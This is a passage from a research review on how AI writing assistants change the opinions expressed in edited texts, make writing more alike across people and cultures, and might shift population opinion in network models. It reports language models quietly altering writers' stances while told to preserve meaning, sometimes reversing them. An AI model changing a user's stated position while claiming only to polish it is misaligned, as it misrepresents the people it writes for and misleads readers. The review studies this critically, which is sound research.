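| GPT-5.6 Luna | 18.8% | 0.9% | 11.2% | 1.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.0% | 4.0% | 12.9% | 1.7% |

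Some of the flips are scoring errors. Five programs score each text by comparing its embedding with the average embeddings of texts for and against the position. They correctly classify only 82% of human-written texts about feminism, compared with 93% for the death penalty. Random errors should produce flips in both directions, but with Gemma 3 12B, flips toward feminism were about 145 times as common as flips away from it.

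Errors that depend on tone are a bigger worry. A score measures the programs' confidence that a text is in favour, so it can change when the opinion doesn't. In one tweet, a supporter of Hillary Clinton jokingly asked her campaign to stop emailing. The edited version made the same joke more cheerfully, and its score rose from 0.72 to 0.98. An angry tweet about feminism might get a more favourable score just because a model has made it polite.

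Other edits did reverse the writer's position. One turned a tweet declaring abortion to be murder into a post with the hashtag #ProChoice. Another turned a sarcastic tweet about melting ice, with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax, into a sincere call for climate action. The model seems to have failed to detect the sarcasm, and a writer's position is probably harder to preserve in short tweets full of irony and hashtags than in a letter or an essay.

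A general preference for positive language may explain part of the bias. Gemma's edits moved tweets in favour of both Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, which fits a tendency to turn complaints into praise better than it fits partisanship. This tendency could also explain the result for atheism, because many of the tweets labelled as against it simply express Christian faith, and a more uplifting version sounds more devout. Readers in the study by Röttger and colleagues also found AI-assisted writers more optimistic and less angry.

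Positive language explains the shift on the death penalty less well. Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked the models for statements on each topic, and found a moderate correlation (0.41) between the opinion a model expressed and the bias in its edits. Some of a model's leaning therefore seems to enter the text even when it is instructed to preserve meaning. But a model's stated opinion doesn't reliably predict its edits, since the models made favourable statements about atheism and still moved tweets against it.

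No human approved these edits. People would presumably notice if an assistant turned their attack on feminism into an endorsement, but the smaller shifts are more likely to stay in the text, since the writers in the British study rarely edited anything. LinkedIn offered a similar button for improving posts for more than two years before withdrawing it in 2026.

### More neutral or more extreme

The three groups of researchers gave the models different tasks and measured different things.

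| Test | What the model had to work with | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulhai and colleagues, essay trial | A general question and whatever the participant typed | Essay classed as for, against or neutral | More neutral essays among heavy users |
| Röttger and colleagues | A writer's rating, reasons or paragraph | How extreme the writer seemed to readers | Writers seemed more extreme |
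| Tsirtsis and colleagues | A tweet or argument with a known stance | Score from against to in favour | Texts moved toward one side, which depended on the topic |

The most important factor is probably whether the model is given the writer's position. Participants in the essay trial could ask the chatbot to answer the question without typing their own opinion, whereas every model in the British study received at least the writer's position on a scale. A model given no position may well describe both sides, while a model given one can argue for it, often more firmly than the writer would have.

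Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for this in *IssueBench*, a test of what models write about political issues. They combined 1,000 real requests for writing help, such as "write a blog about", with 212 issues. They tested eight models available in November 2024, including GPT-4o-mini, the model in the essay trial. For 69 of the issues, most of GPT-4o-mini's texts were neutral when the request named the issue without taking a side. These included the ethics of abortion and the impact of social media on society. The question about money and happiness resembles these issues.

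On 167 of the 212 issues, GPT-4o-mini usually wrote a positive text when asked for one, and on 197 it usually wrote a negative text when asked for one. So the same model can write a neutral essay for a user who types only the question and a one-sided essay for a user who adds an opinion. Giving the model the question about money with and without the writer's opinion would test this explanation directly.

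Models do not always stay neutral when the user takes no side. On 111 issues, GPT-4o-mini's texts mostly favoured one side. Some of these issues, such as domestic violence, are hardly controversial, but the model also consistently supported gender-inclusive language. The largest model from each of the four families tested tended to oppose the death penalty, although Democratic voters in the comparison data were almost evenly split on it. The models studied by Tsirtsis and colleagues also moved posts about the death penalty towards opposing it. A user who asks only for "a post about the death penalty" may therefore get one that opposes it.

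*IssueBench* found that when GPT-4o-mini took the requested side, it often hedged by mentioning a point for the other side. It usually did so on 77 issues in positive texts and 86 in negative ones. This fits less easily with the British study, because hedging should make a writer seem less extreme. But that study compared AI paragraphs with what the same people had written, and people hedge too. If a writer makes three concessions and the model keeps only one, the AI version still seems more extreme than the original.

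When people use a language model to help write a reply online, its input also includes another person's opinion. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) studied 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum. They compared the months before and after ChatGPT's release with the same months a year earlier, and scored comments by their use of phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, such as "gun violence" and "gas prices". After the release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative, while insults and hostility declined. Comments that looked AI-assisted tended to move toward the position of the post they answered. A model that agrees with its input would have this effect. Since people mostly reply to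 their own side, this could make the forum more polarized.

The evidence that AI caused this is weak. Wang and colleagues relied on a detector from 2019, which gave the average comment only a 28.6% chance of being human, even though three-quarters of the period they studied was before ChatGPT's release. They then classed the 30% of comments with the lowest scores as AI-assisted, regardless of how many really were. The data end in March 2023, when few people can have been using ChatGPT to argue on Reddit. The comparison also spans the American midterm elections of November 2022, which could also explain the change. The researchers ran several checks that count against that explanation, but these don't make the detector better at identifying which comments came from a model.

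### The writer's belief and the reader's

The edited tweets can't have changed their writers' opinions, because the people who wrote them in 2016 or earlier never saw the new versions. Participants in the essay trial answered questionnaires about AI, their writing habits and the finished essay, but were not asked whether they thought money leads to happiness. Abdulhai and colleagues infer that the neutral essays failed to convey what participants actually thought. Without a record of those opinions, it is just as possible that some heavy users had no firm view and submitted an essay that suited them.

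The British study recorded the writers' opinions before they saw the AI paragraph, then measured the writers' choices and the readers' impressions. It shows that people endorse texts that somewhat misrepresent them, but not whether they come to believe those texts. When a writer says that the AI paragraph reflects their opinion better than their own, the model may have expressed the opinion better, or reading a fluent, confident version may have strengthened it. The co-writing experiments with slanted assistants make the second explanation plausible, but in the experiment on social media, opinions changed less than half as much as the texts did. Ordinary editing changes the text less than those assistants did, so any effect on the writer's belief is probably small. Researchers could check by asking writers to rate the proposition again a week later.

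Röttger and colleagues showed paragraphs from the main study to 7,996 new readers and measured their agreement with the proposition before and after reading. On a 100-point scale, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further toward the writer's side than paragraphs the same writers wrote without AI. The difference was 2.87 points where AI had greatly changed readers' impressions of the writer, with no detectable advantage where it had changed them little.

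In a separate experiment, 802 readers decided how much of 20 pence to entrust to a paragraph's author, who could return some of it with a profit. They entrusted 2.49 pence more to AI-assisted writers when the distortion was high and 0.58 pence more when it was low.

The researchers conclude that distortion makes AI text more persuasive and its authors more trusted, but they did not assign the amount of distortion at random. They selected the 200 pairs of paragraphs with the largest differences in ratings and the 200 with the smallest. Large differences mostly occur when the writer's own paragraph is weak. For example, AI raised perceived confidence by 18.3 points for writers at the 10th percentile of perceived confidence, but by only 2.6 points for those at the 90th. The high-distortion pairs therefore probably contain many poor human paragraphs that almost any competent rewrite would improve.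 The measure of distortion also averages over 20 attributes, including clarity and informativeness, so the result does not show that seeming more extreme makes text more persuasive.

An AI edit can change readers' opinions without changing the writer's. If it makes a resident's mild objection to water meters sound firm, the resident's own view may not change, but neighbours who read the printed letter may take the resident for a firm opponent and become slightly more opposed themselves.

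## Whether AI-assisted writing becomes more alike

Homogenization is a fall in the differences between texts or ideas produced by different people. For example, if many residents have the same assistant polish their letters to a newspaper about water meters, the letters may become more alike, even if every writer is happy with the result. Detecting this requires comparing many letters. In Abdulhai and colleagues' study, the essays that models revised clustered in the same region of the embedding space, which is one sign of homogenization. But texts can become more alike in their wording, their ideas or both, and the usual measures don't separate these well.

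### Measuring similarity

Suppose that three residents write to the paper:

- Ana: "Meters are fair because careful households pay less."
- Ben: "Meters are unfair because large households pay more."
- Carla: "Anyone who rarely runs the tap shouldn't subsidise a neighbour's swimming pool."

Ana and Ben disagree, but five of their eight words are the same and in the same order. Ana and Carla make much the same argument with no words in common.

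The simplest measure is the share of word sequences that are distinct. Ana's and Ben's sentences contain 14 two-word sequences, but "meters are" and "households pay" each occur twice, so only 12 are distinct, or 86%. For Ana and Carla, the share is 100%. By this measure, Ana's letter is more like her opponent Ben's than her ally Carla's.

Embeddings can be used to detect that Ana and Carla are writing about the same thing. Researchers usually compute the cosine similarity of two texts, which is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. It is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. The average over all pairs gives a score for the collection. But Ana and Ben would probably score high too, since both write about meters and household bills. A high average can therefore mean shared ideas or just a shared topic.

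The third method is to count distinct ideas. A person or a language model lists the points in each text and groups those that match. Here the count would be two, one shared by Ana and Carla and one from Ben. This method comes closest to measuring what most people worry about, but the result depends on how finely the reader divides the ideas.

### Essays, stories and lists of ideas

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, used all three kinds of measure. They hired 38 freelance writers to produce 300 short essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. The writers worked alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 further trained on human preferences. Each model contributed about a third of the text and around 40% of the main points in the essays it was used for.

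Only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. The share of five-word sequences that repeated an earlier one rose from 0.9% in essays written alone to 2.3% in those written with InstructGPT. To count ideas, the researchers had another model summarize each essay in about seven points, then grouped similar points. At one setting, 79% of the points were distinct when people wrote alone, 78% with GPT-3 and 74% with InstructGPT. These differences are small, and the grouping relied on shared words, so it could easily have counted Ana's and Carla's argument as two ideas. The sentences that writers typed themselves stayed as varied as before. The essays became more alike mainly because they contained the model's text, and less because writers adopted its language or ideas.

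In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) used the model only to suggest plots. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story and randomly assigned them to work alone, with access to one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, or with access to up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. They rated stories by writers with access to up to five ideas 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which included how publishable a story seemed, than stories written alone. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained the most.

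The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, the similarity of each story to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points when writers could get one idea from the model and by 0.72 when they could get up to five. Each increase is about a tenth of the range of similarity scores among stories written without AI. Shared plots probably explain this better than shared phrasing, because the model provided only a starting point. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer benefits but readers get a narrower selection of stories.

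The convergence may depend on how people use the model. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated the experiment with plots from ten AI personas, characters the researchers told the model to play. The resulting stories were as varied as those by people working alone. But an ordinary chatbot doesn't adopt a different persona for each user.

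Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, compared ChatGPT with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with cryptic suggestions for artists. Each person's own ideas were about equally similar to one another with either tool, but different people's ideas overlapped more when they used ChatGPT, which users could not have noticed from their own lists alone. The study had only 36 participants, but De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies and also found convergence in meaning across users, which was small but statistically significant. The convergence was stronger in idea-generation tasks that restrict the range of suitable answers.

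The differences are much larger when a model writes the whole text. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev, in which human essays added roughly two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4 essays did.

Few of these results concern what people produce after they stop using a model. PsyPost describes an analysis of studies that gave participants a new creative task to do without a model after they had used one. Their work still seemed more alike, though the researchers call this evidence preliminary. If the finding holds up, it would be evidence that people absorb patterns from the model.

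### Indian and American writers

A model's writing is closer to some people's than to others'. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all lifelong residents of their country, and randomly assigned each to write alone or with suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. Everyone wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers did not slant the model, but its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

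The average cosine similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, a difference of *d* = 0.44. To measure how far each group had moved toward the other, the researchers compared AI-assisted texts from one country with unassisted texts from the other. Assistance brought the Indians' texts closer to the Americans' natural style by *d* = 0.22, and the Americans' texts closer to the Indians' by *d* = 0.12. AI suggestions made up 53% of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans', so the Indians' heavier use may explain part of this difference.

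A program trained to tell the two groups' writing apart was right 90.6% of the time when people wrote without AI and 83.5% when they wrote with it. For the emails, which mention no festivals or dishes, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time. Grammar doesn't seem to explain the drop, because the suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

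Participants often ignored the first suggestion and wrote about what they really liked, but their details differed from those of people writing alone. One person writing alone about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Another, writing with suggestions, also mentioned lamps but called the festival a time for family gatherings, "joyous celebrations" and warmth. Someone writing alone about biryani specified the Malabar style and nutmeg, while someone with suggestions praised its "rich flavors and spices". Three of the 36 Indians with suggestions chose sushi and none of those writing alone did, but three is too few to show that the model changed anyone's choice.

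The Indian writers' texts used a wider range of words with AI assistance than without it, which brought them level with the Americans' texts. Texts can therefore become more alike even as the vocabulary within each one becomes more varied.

Random assignment makes the main result credible, but the evidence is less precise than the paper's statistics suggest. The test for the rise from 0.48 to 0.54 treats 6,960 pairs of texts as independent observations, but they come from only 118 people, each of whom appears in many pairs. A larger group of Indian writers would provide a much better estimate.

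### From style to thought

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) looked for convergence outside the laboratory, in 318,490 stories from Reddit, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 computer science abstracts. They scored each text for the complexity of its writing and calculated the variance of the scores each month. A fall in this variance means that fewer texts are unusually simple or complex.

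After ChatGPT's release, the variance fell relative to its earlier trend in all three collections. It had already been falling among the abstracts, and the decline became almost three times as steep. The share of AI-written text, estimated with an AI detector, predicted later changes in variance for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news. The test for the stories allowed for delays of up to 20 months, which is long for data that end two years after the release.

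They then had three models rewrite 1,000 older stories and 1,000 older abstracts. The variance usually fell, by as much as half, but it rose when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts. Most rewritten texts had almost the same embedding as the original, which the researchers take as evidence that the rewrites kept the original content. Their field results cover only complexity, so neither part of the study shows that ideas converged.

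Style can still carry information about a writer's values, and rewriting can remove some of it. The researchers trained programs to infer people's traits from their writing, then applied the programs to rewritten versions. For moral values, the average accuracy score fell from 0.64 to 0.58. Random guessing would score 0.52, so rewriting removed about half of the programs' advantage over guessing.

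In a separate review, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue that the convergence extends to perspectives and reasoning. In their account, models learn to favour common expressions over rare ones, from text that overrepresents wealthy English-speaking populations. Millions of people then see similar suggestions. This gives people who once had different cues some of the same ones, and cues partly determine what comes to mind. If a model always explains its answers in explicit steps, users may also come to think that good reasoning looks like that. Their writing can end up in the training text of later models, which would reinforce the pattern.

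As an example of what could be lost, the review describes how Menominee children in the United States often grouped animals by ecological relationships, such as a shared habitat, while European-American children tended to group them by biological category. If a chatbot taught both groups to sort by category, it would change how the Menominee children think about animals, not only the words they use.

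The review's evidence weakens as it moves from language to reasoning. For perspectives, the review relies on experiments such as those by Jakesch and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues, which found changes within one session. For reasoning, much of the evidence concerns how models reason, or how much effort people put into an essay. The mechanism is plausible, but none of the cited studies followed users for years to see whether they come to solve problems in the same way. The review lists such long-term studies as missing.

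### Whether different models give the same answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that using different companies' models does little to keep people's writing from converging, because the models give similar answers. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users and had each model answer every request 50 times. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river, and a smaller cluster was about a weaver.

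Some answers were identical, such as the motto two models wrote for a social media page about success. Both models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, though, so they are hardly independent. It is more telling that DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both used the phrase "elevate your iPhone" when describing a line of phone cases. Neuroscience News reports that a study of creativity tasks also found repetitive answers across Gemini, GPT and Llama models.

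In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues objected that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues had compared it with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which score about 0.1, though they describe this only as a reference for the scale. Any two sensible answers to the same question will score higher than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found that these already had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

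This accounts for much, but not all, of the reported convergence. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas still exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas. In the original data, 61% of pairs did so, even with a setting meant to make answers more varied. The critics also dispute the two clusters, because 90.2% of the answers they examined in the original team's data used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. The original description is therefore wrong, but someone who asks for a metaphor about time is even more likely to get a river than "two clusters" suggests.

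The more serious objection is that Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and perhaps most people would do so if asked. Showing that models narrow human expression requires knowing how varied it would be without them. The experiments with essays and stories include that comparison, so they are better evidence of homogenization despite being much smaller.

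Prompting can reduce the repetition. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea for each topic fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers, but the number of distinct ideas did not reliably increase.

Preference training may not be the original source of the repetition. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) took a model that had only learned to continue text and trained it on about a thousand example answers, including 30 metaphors but none about time. The trained model favoured one comparison for time and for three of the four other subjects tested. Adding an example that compared time to a sandwich did not lead the model to use that comparison, and 48% of its answers still compared time to a river. The researchers conclude that the preference was already in the model and that learning to answer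 requests brought it out. Padmakumar and He's writers may have avoided this repetition with GPT-3 because that model was continuing their own sentences instead of answering a question.

### Computer code before and after ChatGPT

Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, argues that researchers have been too quick to treat similar wording as evidence of similar ideas. The two are hard to separate in prose but easier to separate in a computer program, because a programmer can rename every variable without changing what the program does. Burtch studied 61,565 public submissions made between 2019 and mid-2026 to Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best machine-learning program for a given task. Everyone in a competition works on the same problem, which makes it hard to mistake a change of topic for a change in diversity.

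The study first looks at the "seed" that programmers often set to make a program's random choices repeatable. Any number will do, but many choose 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. When ChatGPT came out, about 42% of the submissions that set a seed used the number 42, and the share was growing by 0.3 percentage points a month. Growth then rose to about 1.2 points a month, and the share reached 91.9% by May 2026. Programmers had evidently begun to draw on a common source, but their choice of seed doesn't show how they solved the problem.

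For the main analysis, Burtch removed the seeds and comments and measured each program in two ways. The first counts the words and word pairs in the code, giving more weight to rarer ones. The second is an embedding from a model trained to find programs that do similar things. In a check with artificial programs, the word counts grouped programs by naming style, while the embedding grouped them by method.

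Burtch then calculated the effective rank of the programs in a competition, which is roughly the number of independent ways they differ, and the average distance between them.

| Measure | Level at ChatGPT's release | Change in monthly trend (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance, wording | 0.777 | −0.0017 (−0.0029 to −0.0005) |
| Average distance, approach | 0.556 | −0.0007 (−0.0021 to 0.0006) |
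| Effective rank, wording | 33.5 | −0.160 (−0.239 to −0.081) |
| Effective rank, approach | 25.2 | +0.044 (−0.019 to 0.106) |

Over three and a half years, the average distance in wording fell by about 9%. The estimated change in approach was about 5% and not statistically significant, but its interval includes a fall as large as the one in wording, so average distance alone can't show that approaches stayed diverse. Effective rank distinguishes wording from approach much more clearly, because the two intervals don't overlap. Among people who had competed before ChatGPT, the distance in wording fell by 0.032 and the distance in approach by only 0.002, so an influx of beginners can't explain the pattern.

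Approaches also show some sign of convergence. Burtch trained a program to recognize comments written by a language model. In competitions where the share of these comments was ten percentage points higher, the average distance was 0.017 lower in wording and 0.009 lower in approach. Both associations were statistically significant. Overall, wording clearly converged, while approach converged much less, if at all.

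The convergence was greatest in variable names and in routine steps such as loading data and drawing charts. There was none in the choice of machine-learning algorithm. Burtch's explanation is that people become more alike only in the choices they leave to the assistant. A competitor might tell the assistant which algorithm to use but not what to call the variables, so the assistant fills in its usual names.

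### Opinion and moral writing

If delegation is the right explanation, the effect on opinion writing depends on what writers leave to the assistant. A resident who asks for a letter against water meters has chosen her side, but she may leave the reasons and examples to the model. If two hundred opponents do the same, the local newspaper could print as many letters against meters as before, but with three different arguments among them instead of twenty. Counting the letters on each side would not detect this change.

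The experiments on prose fit this account fairly well. Agarwal and colleagues' participants mostly chose their own festival and used the suggestions to describe how people celebrate it. Padmakumar and He's writers took around 40% of their main points from the model. The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed also took up topics they had not planned to discuss. However, Burtch cites a 2026 experiment in which ChatGPT polished students' solutions without narrowing their ideas.

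Kaggle also rewards people for finding a better approach than everyone else, and a public ranking shows whether they have succeeded. Someone writing to a newspaper loses nothing by repeating a common argument and may never find out that it is common. Burtch expects ideas to converge more where people have little reason to differ, or where they trust the model's judgement over their own. Both conditions seem likely in everyday opinion writing.

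Wording and approach are also harder to separate when the subject is moral. Renaming a variable doesn't change what a program does. But if an assistant changes "unfair to large families" to "costly for larger households" in a letter opposing meters, the complaint is now about expense rather than justice, even though the letter still opposes meters for the sake of the same people. The letter's embedding might barely change. Convergence in style can therefore remove a moral idea from a debate.

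Field evidence on ideas is scarce and mixed. A comparison of applicants' essays from before and after ChatGPT's release found that the later essays varied more in their words and less in their concepts, which is nearly the opposite of Burtch's result. Raters still found the later essays more creative. Neither study covers arguments about public questions. A suitable study would compare letters about the same kind of dispute from before and after 2022, with readers counting the distinct reasons on each side.

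It would also need recent letters by people who had not used a model, and these are becoming hard to find. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three of the requests in the Hivemind debate from paid participants online, but left the answers out of their analysis because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

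## Mathematical models of spread through a population

If researchers gave half of a town a writing assistant and compared the two halves a year later, they would miss part of the assistant's effect, because the other half would have spent the year reading AI-edited letters and talking to the people who sent them. A whole society also has no control group. Researchers therefore write down rules for how people influence one another and calculate what happens when thousands of people follow them repeatedly. The results are only as reliable as the rules, but they can show whether a small bias in each edited post would fade or build up, and which quantities determine the outcome.

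### An AI editor between neighbours

Tsirtsis and colleagues built a model of this kind to find out where the editing biases they had measured might lead. It extends one that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and everyone has an innate opinion, the one they would hold without hearing from anybody else. In each round, people read their neighbours' posts and form a new opinion:

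new opinion = *λ* × innate opinion + (1 − *λ*) × average opinion in neighbours' posts.

The number *λ* is a person's stubbornness. At 1 they ignore everyone, and at 0 they simply adopt the average of what they read. They read posts that an AI has edited, however, and in the simplest version of the model the AI turns an opinion *x* into

*mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*.

Here *ν* is the AI's neutral point, the opinion that it leaves unchanged, and *m* is the share of a post's distance from *ν* that remains after the edit. "Neutral" is only a mathematical label, since *ν* can lie well to one side. If *m* and *ν* are both 0.8, a post against water meters moves from 0.2 to 0.32, an undecided one moves from 0.5 to 0.56, and one at 0.8 does not move.

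If the town's average innate opinion is 0.5, editing everyone's posts once raises the average posted opinion by

(1 − *m*)(*ν* − average opinion) = 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

Tsirtsis and colleagues call this the one-off bias. Now suppose that every resident has a stubbornness of 0.3. Under the two formulas, each new opinion is then 30% innate opinion, 56% the neighbours' real opinions and 14% the AI's neutral point. The AI therefore has the same effect as an extra neighbour whom everyone listens to and whose opinion never changes.

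After one round the average opinion is 0.542, a rise of less than 0.06 because residents give their neighbours only 70% of the weight. In the next round they read posts by people whose opinions have already risen, and the AI edits those posts too. The average climbs to 0.566, then 0.579, and levels off at about 0.595, for a total shift of about 0.095.

If everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others, the final shift equals the one-off bias multiplied by

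(1 − *λ*) / (*λ* + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*)).

With *λ* = 0.3 this factor is 0.7/0.44, or 1.59, so the network amplifies the bias. With *λ* = 0.6 it is 0.4/0.68, or 0.59, so the network dampens the bias and the final shift is only about 0.035.

The network amplifies the bias only if *m*(1 − *λ*) is greater than *λ*. When *m* = 0.8, the stubbornness *λ* must be below about 0.44. Since *m* is always less than 1, the network can't amplify the bias if people give at least half the weight to their innate opinion. The average can never move past *ν*, however easily people change their minds.

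### Simulations on real networks

Tsirtsis and colleagues ran simulations that replaced the straight-line formula with the edits Gemma 3 12B had made on each topic. They used a network of 81,306 Twitter users with about 1.8 million follower links, then repeated the simulations with data from Facebook and Google Plus. In the main results, the AI edited the posts of 60% of users. On abortion, 40% of users started out in favour. The average opinion stayed against when nobody used the AI, and became more favourable as more people used it.

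The researchers then varied stubbornness and the initial balance of opinion. The shift was largest when people were easily influenced and the two sides were almost equal, with the AI favouring the slightly smaller one. At most, it was 8.9 times the one-off bias.

The maximum factor of 8.9 comes from the most favourable case and is not a forecast. In the simple formula, it requires a stubbornness of about 0.1 or less, whatever the value of *m*. The simulations can differ from the formula because the real edits don't follow a straight line and some accounts have far more followers than others. Even a high multiple can produce a small shift. If the one-off bias is 0.01, a factor of 8.9 moves opinion by less than a tenth of the scale.

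The simulations also assume that people who use the AI always accept its edits, and that readers take each post at face value. Users' innate opinions are unrelated to whom they follow, whereas real people often follow those who agree with them. The simulations leave out news, elections and conversations away from the network. Some of these assumptions probably exaggerate the effect, because real users reject some edits and readers may give less weight to a post that sounds generated.

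An AI can also mediate between people when it explains a post to its readers, and the company that runs it can influence the direction of the bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested X's "Explain this post" button by giving the Grok model the button's published instructions with 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Grok's claims supported the pro-choice posts 35% of the time and the pro-life posts more than half the time. The researchers traced most of this difference to an instruction to provide insights "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". When they removed it, they found no statistically significant bias. The test covers only abortion posts from 2016, but it suggests that a platform could change *ν* by editing one sentence of its instructions.

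### How stubborn people are

Only some of the simulations' inputs come from measurements.

| Input | Source of the value |
|---|---|
| How the AI changes a post | Measured on real tweets and arguments |
| Who is connected to whom | Real network data |
| How much influence each connection has | Assumed |
| Innate opinions | Assumed and assigned at random |
| Share of people who use the AI | Assumed, 60% in the main results |
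| Stubbornness | Assumed, averaging 0.3 in the main results |

Psychologists have measured something close to stubbornness in experiments on advice. Participants estimate a number, such as the distance between two cities, then see someone else's estimate and may revise their own. The weight of advice is the share of the gap between the two estimates that they close. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, participants closed 32% of the gap when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice.

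In the opinion model, these figures correspond to a stubbornness of 0.68, 0.63 and 0.52. All three are above 0.5, so in the simple version of the model the network would dampen the AI's bias. The main simulations use 0.3, which describes people much easier to influence than the average participant in these experiments.

Measuring only one revision may overstate how stubborn people are in the long run, though. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* (Vande Kerckhove, Martin and colleagues, 2016), 861 people in groups of six estimated proportions of colour or numbers of objects in pictures, then twice saw the others' answers and revised their own. In the colour task, the median distance from the group's average fell by 24% after the first exchange and by another 16% after the second. If people gave a fixed weight to their original answer, as in the opinion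 model, nearly all the movement would come in the first round. Instead they kept moving in the second, though by less, and the researchers suspected that the groups would never fully agree.

These tasks had correct answers, and Vande Kerckhove and colleagues excluded political and religious questions. Someone who readily changes a guess about the number of objects in a picture may hardly change their view on abortion. Averages can also hide differences between people. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* points out that a mean weight of advice of 0.3 does not imply that everyone moves 30% of the way towards the advice. A population in which some people never change their opinions and others copy their neighbours could behave quite differently from one in which everyone is moderately stubborn.

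Evidence for the model as a whole is limited. Chacoma and Zanette (2015) complained in *Opinion Formation by Social Influence* that models of opinion formation largely lacked an empirical basis. Friedkin and Johnsen's model is better supported than most, and *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) reports that experiments have validated it for small and medium-sized groups. A network of 81,000 people is much larger than those groups. The persuasion experiments with long follow-ups give some support to the idea of an innate opinion, since most of the change they produced disappeared within months.

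### Models that learn from their users

Tsirtsis and colleagues treat the AI as fixed, but developers train new models on what people write and which answers they prefer. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that when people and AI influence each other, a population can become permanently confident in a false belief.

In the mathematical model, everyone is trying to estimate an unknown quantity, such as how much water the meters would save. In each round, people make a new, imperfect measurement and consult a chatbot that has learned from all of them. They treat its answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it. A resident who believes that the meters save 10% hears 10% from the chatbot and becomes more confident. The chatbot then learns from her confidence and passes it on to everyone else.

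Let *a* be the weight that the chatbot gives to each user's belief and *b* the weight that each user gives to the chatbot's. With *n* users, confidence that passes from the users to the chatbot and back is multiplied by *nab*. If this product is above 1, confidence grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so the evidence soon has almost no effect and the users become certain of an estimate they formed early on. If the product is below 1, the estimates converge on the truth. With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 when *a* and *b* are both above 0.1.

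With a billion users, this condition seems easy to meet only if *a* stays the same as the population grows. If the chatbot averages its users' beliefs, *a* is 1/*n* and the product is *b*, so lock-in occurs only if people give the chatbot's belief more weight than their own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to shrink as groups grow. Nobody has measured either weight for a real chatbot. The proof also doesn't establish how wrong the final belief would be, and a town that settled on 9.9% when the truth was 10% would count as locked in.

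To include opinions expressed in words, the researchers used GPT-4.1-Nano to simulate both 100 people and an "authority" that summarized their beliefs. The simulated people consulted the authority repeatedly, and on all four topics their beliefs converged near one end of the scale. On the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, they began with an average near 0.5 and ended around 0.9. An authority that only averaged their beliefs would probably have kept them near the middle, so bias in the model may have shifted them.

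Other simulations give more reason for caution about using language models in place of people. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), agents gave over 80% of the weight to others' opinions, far more than people do in the advice experiments. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) found that the agents' final opinions depended little on their initial ones, and more on the topic and the model's biases.

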